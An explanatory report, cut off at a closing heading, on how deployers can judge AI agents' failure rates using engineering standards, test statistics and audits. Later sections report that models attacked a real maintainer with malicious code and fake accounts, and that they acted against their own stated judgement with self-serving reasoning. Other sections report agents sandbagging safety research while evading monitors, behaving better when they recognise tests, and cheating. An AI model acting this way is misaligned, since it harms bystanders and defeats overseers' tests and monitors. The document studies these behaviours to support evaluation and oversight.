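The British test is stricter than the Hand formula, under which the retailer need not spend $20,000 on checks to prevent $16,000 of losses. If those losses were injuries to customers, the British test would probably require the checks, because $20,000 is not grossly disproportionate to $16,000.

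### Evidence in proportion to consequences

Some newer standards call for more evidence when the consequences of failure are worse, but don't set a failure rate. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, covers AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. A company defines the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role, which the FDA calls the context of use. It then assesses the model's risk, plans and gathers evidence in proportion to that risk, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

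Model risk combines how much a decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants so it can send them home. Nothing else informs the decision, and a mistake could kill someone, so the model risk is high. In another example, a model uses images to check that every vial of a drug contains the correct volume, while the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. A wrong volume would be serious, but the independent measurements reduce the model's influence, so the risk is medium.

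The second rating seems a little generous, because a sample would reveal that a whole batch was underfilled but would usually miss one bad vial. Still, the framework gives deployers useful options when the evidence for a model is too weak. The company can rely on the model less, add controls, test it more rigorously, change the modelling approach or abandon the use. When a person works with the model, the FDA wants companies to evaluate the two together.

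UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It sets no maximum failure rate. After release, the company must track indicators that would show that a claim in the safety case is false. For example, if the case assumes that a delivery robot always stops for children, a few near misses would undermine the case even though nobody was hurt. A deployer could treat an agent's near misses the same way.

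### When an engineer cannot vouch for a design

Professional codes apply to the individual who approves a design. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to put public safety first. They must not sign plans on subjects in which they lack competence, or plans not prepared under their direction and control, and they may approve only documents that conform to applicable standards. If a client insists on a design that does not conform, the engineer must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. If someone overrules the engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must tell the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

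An engineer can coordinate a project with parts designed by others, as long as the qualified engineers who prepared each part sign for it. A language-model agent is hard to fit into this arrangement because the developer usually does not sign for the model's fitness for a particular job, and the deployer's engineer cannot examine the model well enough to do so. The code would not stop the retailer from using an agent, since the retailer's software staff are probably not licensed engineers. But a licensed engineer who could not vouch for an agent controlling a water-treatment plant would have to refuse to sign, even if the client accepted the risk.

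### What a language-model agent changes

These codes rely on a written description of what the system should do. The tests for level A software are based on the requirements and must exercise the branches in the code, partly to reveal code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. The individual parts of a language model don't correspond to requirements, because the model learned its behaviour from examples. The branch test would also be meaningless, because a model performs much the same calculations for any input, so a handful of requests could exercise nearly all its code.

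The argument from possible perfection also fails for the refund agent, because the retailer already knows from the agent's four errors in 400 tests that it is imperfect. The argument could still apply to the short program that restricts the agent to one account.

Another assumption is that designers can bound the inputs. A pressure sensor reports a number within a known range, while a customer can write anything to a refund agent. The same problem arises in aviation, where the FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex aircraft system and relies on disciplined development to find errors. A deployer that buys a model can't rely on this, because it had no part in the model's development.

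Engineers also need to know how a system can fail. The FAA's example is a system that warns pilots of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. The software may be complicated, but it can only give a false alert, give misleading information or fail to warn. A refund agent that works within one account and can only pay, refuse or pass the request to a clerk can fail in almost as few ways, while an agent that can write and run its own programs can fail in many more. The deployer's choice of tools therefore determines how far anyone can predict the agent's failures.

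Finally, the codes are written for systems whose changes are controlled. After any modification to a certified aircraft, the manufacturer must at least assess whether the existing safety analysis still applies. An AI vendor may replace a model without telling anyone. A deployer can therefore ask for a fixed version and advance notice of updates, but vendors eventually retire old versions.

The deployer can largely restore the last two of these four assumptions through the agent's tools and the contract with the vendor, but it can do much less about the missing specification and the open-ended inputs. Even excellent test results would therefore not justify calling an agent "SIL 2".

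### The refund agent and the hospital agent

A wrong refund has no safety effect on the FAA's scale. The engineering codes mostly concern injury, so the retailer would need its own scale for lost money and privacy. Most disclosures would rank at or below minor injury or damage, the lowest category on the Engineers Ireland chart. But if the agent gave a customer's address to a violent former partner, the customer could be seriously injured or killed, which is one category higher. The retailer can remove most of that risk by hiding addresses from the agent.

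An agent with access to a hospital's scheduling system starts in the higher category because it could delay an urgent operation and the patient could die. If it misread a priority code the same way for every heart patient, several could die before anyone noticed, which the FAA's scale would class as catastrophic.

Suppose the hospital's agent makes 20 bookings an hour around the clock and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and that one in 1,000 of those errors is dangerous. With these invented figures, it would make a dangerous booking about every 5,000 hours, or seven months. The loosest hourly limit, for SIL 1, is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, so the agent would fail 20 times too often. Even if its error rate fell to 0.1 per cent, it would still fail at twice the limit.

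The hospital could reduce dangerous failures by adding a separate program that compares every urgent referral with the bookings and alerts a nurse if a patient has no slot in time. To reach one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2, the program and the nurse together could miss no more than one dangerous booking in 200. The program must read the original referrals, because relying on the agent's summaries would repeat the agent's mistakes.

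How often the check runs also matters, because a missing booking goes unnoticed until someone looks for it. The FAA calls such a fault a latent failure. One way to meet its guidance on the most serious latent failures is to keep the failure rate, multiplied by the time a fault can go undetected, below one in 1,000. Under that rule, the hospital would have to run its program at least every five hours.

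In the FDA's terms, the risk is high if the agent alone decides who waits, and lower if a nurse independently ranks the urgent patients. The FDA's draft would not cover hospital scheduling, but the same reasoning applies.

### Targets and false precision

A deployer that sets a target has to decide what failure rate it will tolerate before it sees the test results. Without a target, a retailer that has already paid for an agent may accept whatever rate the agent achieved. Targets also direct effort towards the worst harms. The hospital's calculation shows that a modest, separate check would achieve more than improving the agent tenfold would.

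The main objection is that such numbers look more exact than they are. Concorde's regulators guessed that there were 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and their successors still use the resulting figure. The retailer's break-even figure also depends on a rough guess, in this case about legal bills. Its earlier sums assumed that a disclosure would cost $50,000, so checking every request broke even at one disclosure in 250,000 requests. If a disclosure really cost $500,000, the break-even rate would be one in 2.5 million. A manager who sees "one in 250,000" in a report may not realise that it depends on that guess.

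The FAA exempts emergency exits and lighting from its usual probability analysis because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate their likelihood. It requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. This is a good precedent for agents that receive an open-ended range of requests. For those agents, a rule against ever opening a second customer's account is easier to verify than a rate of wrongful disclosures.

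Refusing all software that lacked a proven failure rate would also have been a mistake. According to Rushby, software that warns pilots when they are approaching the ground has largely ended a type of accident that once caused half of all aviation deaths. An agent that finds urgent patients whom overworked schedulers miss could likewise save lives without meeting even the lowest safety integrity level (SIL).

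Deployers should still set tolerable failure rates, but only to the nearest factor of ten, and for the agent, its limits and the human checks combined. The retailer might decide on no more than one disclosure in a million requests and one wrong refund in 100. It could reasonably expect to test the refund rate directly, but for the disclosure rate it would have to rely mainly on the software that restricts the agent's access.

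## How much testing supports a claim about failure rates

In 400 tests, the retailer's agent made four wrong refunds and disclosed nobody's data. If the retailer tolerates one wrong refund in 100 requests and one disclosure in a million, these results are within its limits, but they don't show that the agent will stay within them over many thousands of future requests. An agent can easily do better in 400 tests than it would over that many requests, just by luck. The retailer needs to know how high its agent's failure rates could be, given these results.

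### The rule of three

Suppose the agent discloses data on a fraction *p* of requests. If the requests are independent, it handles *n* of them in a row without a disclosure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that disclosed data once in 100 requests would complete 400 tests without a disclosure about 2 per cent of the time, so the retailer's clean record is good evidence against a rate that high. At one in 1,000, the agent would do so 67 per cent of the time, so the same record is very weak evidence against that rate.

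The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent passes 400 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate of 0.75 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or 150 disclosures a month at the retailer's volume. The true rate may be far lower, but these tests can't show that it is.

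| Tests without a disclosure | Highest rate they fail to rule out | Disclosures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 per cent | 5,200 a month |
| 400 | 0.75 per cent | 150 a month |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 a month |
| 750,000 | 1 in 250,000 | About 1 a year |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | About 1 every four years |

The retailer would need 12.5 years of its own traffic without a single disclosure to support a claim that it meets its limit of one disclosure in a million.

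*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies this arithmetic to agents that earn autonomy through approved actions. It warns that a bound on the failure rate per action is not a bound on the total risk. At a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, 1,000 unattended actions have a 99.3 per cent chance of including at least one failure.

### What counts as a test

The formula assumes that each test gives the agent an independent chance to fail. If the retailer wrote 40 requests and ran each ten times, an agent that handles a given request the same way every time has faced only 40 tests, and the bound rises to about 7 per cent. Changing the customer's name in each copy would hardly lower the bound.

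The formula also assumes that the graders notice every failure. If they spot only half of all disclosures, the bound doubles to 1.5 per cent.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that if a human reviewer rejects an agent's bad actions during testing and the deployer counts only the approved ones, a run without failures is evidence of the reviewer's reliability rather than the agent's. A retailer that wants to stop having clerks review the agent's actions has to count the errors in what the agent proposed, before any clerk corrected them.

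### Four wrong refunds in 400

When some tests fail, statisticians use the same reasoning with a longer formula. If an agent makes four errors in 400 tests, the exact upper bound on its error rate is about 2.3 per cent. An agent with that error rate would make four or fewer errors in 400 tests only 5 per cent of the time.

The tests do not show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent is better than the retailer's clerks, who get 2 per cent of refunds wrong. An agent with the same error rate as the clerks would still make four or fewer errors in about one test series in ten. The result is some evidence that the agent is better, and a retailer might reasonably act on it if it can easily reverse a wrong refund.

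More tests would probably settle the matter. Six errors in 600 tests would bring the bound just below 2 per cent. But an agent whose true error rate is 1 per cent would make more than six errors in 600 tests about 40 per cent of the time, so the retailer should plan a larger test to reduce the risk of rejecting a good agent by chance. The clerks' 2 per cent is also an estimate, and if it comes from a small sample of old refunds, the comparison is even less certain.

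It is harder to show that the agent meets the retailer's limit of one wrong refund in 100, because even one error in 400 tests would put the upper bound above 1 per cent. Tests can reliably show that an agent meets this limit only if its true error rate is below 1 per cent. If the rate is exactly 1 per cent, a longer test will not help, because the upper bound will fall towards 1 per cent but usually stay above it.

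### Kinds of failure that testers have not seen

The retailer counted wrong refunds and disclosures because it thought of them beforehand. It may also want to know how likely the next request is to produce some other kind of failure, one that hasn't appeared in the tests. The rule of three doesn't give this probability, because a kind of failure stops being unseen once it appears in a test. The count of unseen kinds is therefore always zero, even if the last ten failures were all different.

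*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a method in which testers recalculate an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure as results come in, and stop when the bound falls below a threshold they chose in advance. If testers checked an ordinary bound after every test and stopped the first time it fell below the threshold, the agent would have many chances to pass by luck. The method accounts for these repeated checks and limits the probability of stopping too early.

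The guarantee covers only cases drawn independently from the same mix as the tests. If none of the test requests came from a customer trying to trick the agent, the method gives no bound on what such a customer could make it do.

### One failure in a billion hours

The rule of three applies to hours as well as requests. The target for catastrophic failures in aircraft is no more than one in a billion hours. To show that a system meets it, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for one copy of the system. Showing that a single hospital scheduling agent meets even the loosest hourly limit in IEC 61508, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, would take 34 years of operation without such a failure.

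Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined whether any method could avoid such long tests. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, testers would wait 1.14 million years to see a failure in one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Testing can take too long even if engineers fix each bug as it appears and predict the final failure rate from the trend. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, six fixes had cut the chance of failure per input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

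Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. However, independence is hard to test because joint failures would be too rare to observe. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

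Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If it received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, their million-year test would take about 16 months. They thought this exception was little help for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. Many office agents are closer to the exception. The retailer could run thousands of copies of its refund agent at once on simulated requests, so computing time need not be the main obstacle.

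The deployer would still have to write realistic requests and judge the results. At $1 for each human check, grading three million tests would cost $3 million, the same as the cost of 60 disclosures. A program could search the agent's messages for other customers' details much more cheaply, but it would miss disclosures it wasn't written to detect.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical tests for software at its strictest level, but also states that they can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

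### Driverless cars in 2016 and 2026

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no higher than that. This would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12 and a half years. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

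Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now runs driverless taxis. It reported in September 2026 that its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's best case. But that case assumed no deaths. In its analysis of data to March 2026, Waymo still gave no separate result for fatal crashes because the mileage was too low for statistical significance.

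The evidence on more common crashes is much stronger. Waymo estimates that over the 220.6 million miles its cars had driven by March 2026, human drivers in the same areas would have had about 50 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Its cars had about three. The exact upper bound for three events is about eight, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. By June the reduction was 95 per cent for these crashes and 82 per cent for crashes causing any injury. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers.

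These averages apply only to the places where the cars drove. Waymo itself reported a reduction in injury crashes of 90 per cent in San Francisco but 62 per cent in Los Angeles, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the independent result. Analysts also object that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

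The record also combines many software versions because, Waymo says, dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each comparison. To approve new software, Waymo relies on a safety case completed before each release rather than on the mileage. That seems right, since a new version can't accumulate 270 million miles before it is released.

Strigini (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to an email discussion among safety engineers. Another participant, Derek Jones, had called the 400-year estimate silly because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use, and that 100,000 cars on public roads is already mass use. He compared this with aviation, where most airliners have turned out to be safe but regulators must decide whether a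 new model will be one of the exceptions.

A retailer might avoid the wait by relying on other retailers' records. If 100 retailers of its size used the same vendor's agent, they would handle three million requests in six weeks. Their combined record would be much better evidence than 400 tests if they used the same model version, gave the agent similar access and reported disclosures honestly. But if only this retailer lets its agent search all customer accounts, a clean record from the others would not measure its main risk.

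### What prior knowledge can add

The rule of three uses none of the retailer's knowledge except the test results. Bayesian reasoning starts with a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the new evidence, and then updates it.

Suppose the retailer has installed ordinary software that restricts the agent to one customer's account. After a careful review of the code, it is 90 per cent sure that the restriction works, in which case disclosures will happen about once in a million requests. If the restriction is broken, the agent will disclose data once in 100 requests. After 400 clean tests, the probability that it is broken is

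(0.1 × 0.99⁴⁰⁰) / (0.1 × 0.99⁴⁰⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 0.002.

The tests have reduced the retailer's doubt from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Its expected disclosure rate is now about one in 50,000 (0.002 per cent), far below the 0.75 per cent that the tests alone could support.

Now suppose that a broken restriction would disclose data only once in 10,000 requests, perhaps because it fails only when two orders share a number. An agent with that fault would pass all 400 tests 96 per cent of the time, so a pass lowers the retailer's estimate of the chance that the restriction is broken only from 10 per cent to 9.6 per cent. The retailer still expects a low disclosure rate, but almost entirely because of what it believed before the tests.

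The usual objection to Bayesian claims about rare failures is that they depend almost entirely on the confidence people had before testing. Strigini recalls that he and Bev Littlewood raised it in a 1993 article, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, about claims that an airliner had less than a one in a billion chance of an accident per hour. The flying done before certification added almost nothing to whatever confidence the engineers started with, and Littlewood and Strigini did not think the other evidence justified that confidence. Strigini still prefers Bayesian reasoning to counting miles alone, because carmakers take many precautions, and those precautions are evidence too.

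Choosing a prior that looks neutral doesn't solve the deployer's problem. One common prior treats every failure rate from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely. On that prior, after 400 clean tests, the chance of a disclosure on the next request is one in 402, which amounts to about 50 disclosures a month, and the agent has only an even chance of handling another 400 requests without one. These estimates are far too pessimistic if the retailer has good reason to trust its access restriction, and an ordinary test cannot correct them.

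*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many clean tests are enough from how likely the model was to be unsafe before testing and how bad each kind of mistake would be. In its example, deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe. To distinguish an unsafe model from one that causes harm half as often, a regulator would need 915 clean tests if the unsafe model causes harm once in 100 uses, 9,204 if once in 1,000, and 92,097 if once in 10,000. If the regulator had started out only 10 per cent sure that the model was unsafe, about half as many tests would be enough.

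A vendor that wants a sale could therefore halve the required testing just by sounding more optimistic. The retailer should write down its prior and the reasons for it before anyone runs the tests, and should also repeat the calculation with a prior that a sceptical customer might choose. A review of the restriction's code is a good reason for confidence because someone else can repeat it, unlike a general impression that the latest models are careful.

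### deVadoss's conformance claim

A correct bound on the failure rate can still mislead if the deployer chose the test cases or the agent could recognise them. deVadoss examined both problems in October 2026, using a formal definition of a failure-rate claim and only simulated data.

In his definition, a conformance claim has eight parts: the agent's exact configuration, the declared mix of cases, a maximum failure rate, the permitted risk of error in the initial audit, the permitted risk of error in later monitoring, an expiry point, a fallback, and the policies the agent may follow. The claim is that this configuration fails less often than the maximum on this mix. If any part is missing, an auditor can't fully check the claim or know when to withdraw it.

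His standard audit uses 400 cases and a maximum failure rate of 5 per cent, and an agent passes if it fails on no more than 11 cases. Twelve failures would be an observed rate of only 3 per cent, but the exact upper bound on the true rate would exceed 5 per cent at the 97.5 per cent confidence level he uses. The refund agent, with four errors, would pass easily. But an agent with a true failure rate of 3.3 per cent, which is within the limit, would pass only a third of the time.

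In 421 of deVadoss's 500 simulated deployments, the agent's true failure rate was above the limit. Agents in that group passed 0.2 per cent of the time when deployers declared their mix of cases honestly, and 46 per cent of the time when deployers overstated the share of easy cases as much as was in their interest. DeVadoss also derives an upper bound on the error that a misleading mix can cause in the average failure rate. The bound is the share of cases that the deployer has misplaced, multiplied by the gap between the failure rates of the hardest and easiest kinds. For example, an agent might mishandle every gift-card order and nothing else. If one order in 20 is a gift-card order, the agent fails 5 per cent of the time, but a retailer that leaves those orders out of its tests will see no failures.

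deVadoss would have someone compare the declared mix with the requests that actually arrive, and charge the deployer for the difference. A heavy enough penalty brought the 46 per cent back down to 0.2 per cent. But this works only if an outsider, such as a cloud platform, can see the deployer's traffic. A retailer that merely wants to avoid fooling itself can draw its 400 tests at random from last month's requests.

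**Recognised tests.** An agent might also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. deVadoss assumed that an agent fails 60 per cent less often on the tests it recognises. If its true failure rate is 6 per cent and it recognises every test, it fails 2.4 per cent of them and passes the audit with probability 0.743. If it recognises half of them, its probability of passing is 0.087.

His remedy is to audit real work. Before the requests arrive, the auditor chooses at random which ones to examine and seals the list cryptographically, so that the agent can't learn it and the auditor can't change it later. The 6 per cent agent then passes with probability 0.002. The auditor must be able to judge the outcomes afterwards without the agent noticing. The main drawback is that the auditor finds a disclosure only after it has affected a real customer.

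In deVadoss's example, an agent works badly for a small group that makes up 1 per cent of the traffic, and an audit of 400 cases usually misses the problem. A larger audit of ordinary traffic is even more likely to miss it. With 1,600 cases, the agent almost always passes because the larger sample confirms more precisely that its average failure rate is below 5 per cent.

If the agent does treat such a group acceptably, the auditor needs 312 of the group's cases to have an 80 per cent chance of showing it. A random sample of 400 contains about four. Collecting 312 at random would take about 31,200 tests, more than six weeks of the retailer's refunds. If the retailer can identify the group in advance, it can test 312 of its orders directly and avoid nearly all of that work. It has to choose the groups before seeing the results, because anyone who searches a long record for a group with few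 failures will eventually find one.

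## Whether an agent's test results predict its conduct in use

A bound on an agent's failure rate holds only for cases like the ones in the test. In use, customers will word their complaints in ways nobody tested, the order database will sometimes fail to respond, and the agent may treat the same request differently on different days. Rabanser and colleagues measured how much these variations change what agents do.

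### What the reliability study measured

The researchers looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other industries judge reliability, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
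| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines them |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The study tested 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps, and people typically answer more than 90 per cent of them correctly. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates airline customers. It had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, so the study used the remaining 26. The researchers ran every task five times. They also had a language model reword each request in five ways, with typos and abbreviations. In addition, they caused faults in about a fifth of tool calls and changed details such as date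 formats and the names of data fields. They did not test customers who try to trick the agent.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate in customer service and very small on GAIA. Most agents handled failed tools and changed formats well, but rewording a request could still change the result, especially on GAIA. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request has only a few actions to choose from, while an agent searching the web can pursue the wrong line of search and never correct it.

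The study's online dashboard gives figures for individual models. The table compares two OpenAI models on the customer-service tasks, with figures from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its page on GPT-5.5.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3 per cent | 79.5 per cent |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
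| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Tasks with no rule broken | 94.9 per cent | 93.6 per cent |

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on whether gains are measured in points or as a share of the remaining shortfall. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 points and reliability by only 8. But GPT-5.5 also eliminated nearly half of GPT-5.2's failures and about two fifths of its shortfall in reliability, so the proportional gains are much closer. The lag is clearer on GAIA, where reliability hardly moved.

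The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average would hide rare, severe failures. The safety score can still mislead. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96, yet it broke at least one rule in about 6 per cent of tasks, and its violations had an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high.

A good score on one kind of work is also weak evidence of how an agent will perform on another. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard dashboard gives GPT-5.5 a consistency score of 0.84 in customer service and 0.61 on GAIA. A retailer that bought an agent to handle refunds would need new tests before using it to research suppliers.

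Mistakes in a test can affect the results as much as the choice of model. On an earlier version of the dashboard, GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" setting scored 67.7 per cent on the verified tasks and 51.6 per cent on the original set, which includes the faulty ones. The faulty tasks also made the model look overconfident, because it sometimes assigned high confidence to a correct answer that the benchmark marked wrong. A retailer that grades its agent against old refund decisions has the same problem, since its clerks got 2 per cent of them wrong.

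Graders also need to check what the agent did, which may differ from what it reported. Gao (2026), in *AGENTEVAL*, asks whether a refund agent moved the money exactly once and changed only the authorised order. In some of Gao's tests, the agent needed a reply from the requester but got none. Checking only the final result marked all six completed runs as failures, while checking each of the agent's obligations found one violation and five runs with inconclusive evidence.

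### Calibration and discrimination

An agent that reports 90 per cent confidence on every task and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its success rate. But the deployer cannot use that confidence to decide which tasks to check, since it is the same for failures and successes.

To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group tasks by the agent's stated confidence and compare average confidence with the success rate in each group. The score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by group size. The agent that always states 90 per cent confidence scores a perfect 1. To measure discrimination, they pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Guessing would score 0.5, as does this agent if ties count as half.

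Another agent might succeed on nine tasks in ten, reporting 60 per cent confidence on every task it gets right and 50 per cent on every task it gets wrong. This agent is badly calibrated, but a retailer could catch every error by sending tasks below 55 per cent to a clerk. Discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, matters more for deciding which tasks to check, while calibration helps the retailer estimate how many errors to expect.

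The study's overall predictability score can hide this difference. It uses the Brier score, which here is 1 minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The agent that always says "90 per cent" scores

1 − (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²) = 0.91,

which is higher than GPT-5.5's 0.84, although its confidence is useless for choosing what to check. It scores well mainly because it seldom fails.

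Even moderate discrimination could save the retailer money. Suppose its agent gets 1 per cent of refunds wrong, has GPT-5.5's discrimination of 0.72, and gives confidence scores that follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong refunds. If clerks checked the fifth of refunds with the lowest confidence, they would see about half of the errors. These checks would cost $4,000 a month and save about $8,000. Checking every refund would cost $20,000 and save $16,000. With GPT-5.2's discrimination of 0.57, checking the lowest fifth would save only about $4,400, slightly more than it would cost.

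These calculations are probably optimistic. The 0.72 comes from only 26 tasks, and for most models in the study, setting aside the least confident customer-service answers improved accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random. The agents also reported their confidence after finishing the task, so the retailer would have to hold each payment until it had the score.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved in customer service but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* therefore recommends measuring the two separately. A better-calibrated agent may have learned only how often it makes mistakes, and a deployer could easily misread this as an ability to recognise them.

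### Asking the agent what it would do

A deployer might also describe a situation to the agent and ask how it would act. This would be an easy substitute for testing if the answers matched the agent's behaviour.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on cybersecurity challenges, with internet access on and some safety filters off. Claude Mythos 5, made by the AI company Anthropic, tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found no real-world harm. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

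Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it carry on. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task once the summary contained about four additions. When allowed to carry on, it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

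Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their conduct depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

The researchers suggest that training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this because they had no access to the training. They also found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad reasoning. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, which human programmers also use. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported a conclusion that let the model continue.

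These were security challenges with safeguards switched off, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that the results apply elsewhere. The results are still a good reason not to rely on interviews. If the retailer asks its agent whether it would show one customer another's address, the agent will almost certainly say no. That answer is evidence of how the agent responds to questions about privacy, but much weaker evidence of what it will do when it finds two orders with the same number and a customer is waiting.

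### Similar work and the maker's reputation

Good performance on similar work seems a safer basis for prediction, but a model may treat tasks differently even when the deployer considers them similar. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the work was framed as research on AI capabilities, and about 10 per cent when it was framed as safety research. It did not disclose this underperformance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

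A manager would probably have treated the two sets of tasks as the same job because they required the same skills. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work but did not find the exact cause. Most deployers don't commission safety research, but some give agents other work that a model could consider ethically doubtful. A retailer whose agent handles refunds well should not assume it will chase unpaid bills equally well, even if both tasks consist of reading accounts and writing to customers.

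The maker's reputation is an even weaker guide. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 8.0 and 62.8 per cent of runs respectively. OpenAI's best model cheated in 0.8 per cent and Anthropic's in 4.1 per cent, so Gemini 4 Neon was far closer to both of them than to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

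Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar spread when they tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. Among Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent, Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. The rate fell in the Anthropic models released after Mythos 5, but rose across successive OpenAI models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A deployer therefore can't assume that a company's newest model behaves best.

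A low rate of bad behaviour in a test can also have causes that may not hold in use. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly concerned practical obstacles, so it might have attacked if attacking had been easier. The newer Anthropic models recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from that. The researchers advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model seems to have known that the situation was simulated. By the same reasoning, a deployer should give a failed test more weight than a passed one.

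Even experts with full access to a model's reasoning can be surprised. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying the behaviour in July was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". AISI had also set up some tasks incorrectly, so that they had no apparent solution, and had not told the models to avoid manipulating people. It said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

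### What Replit's customer could have known

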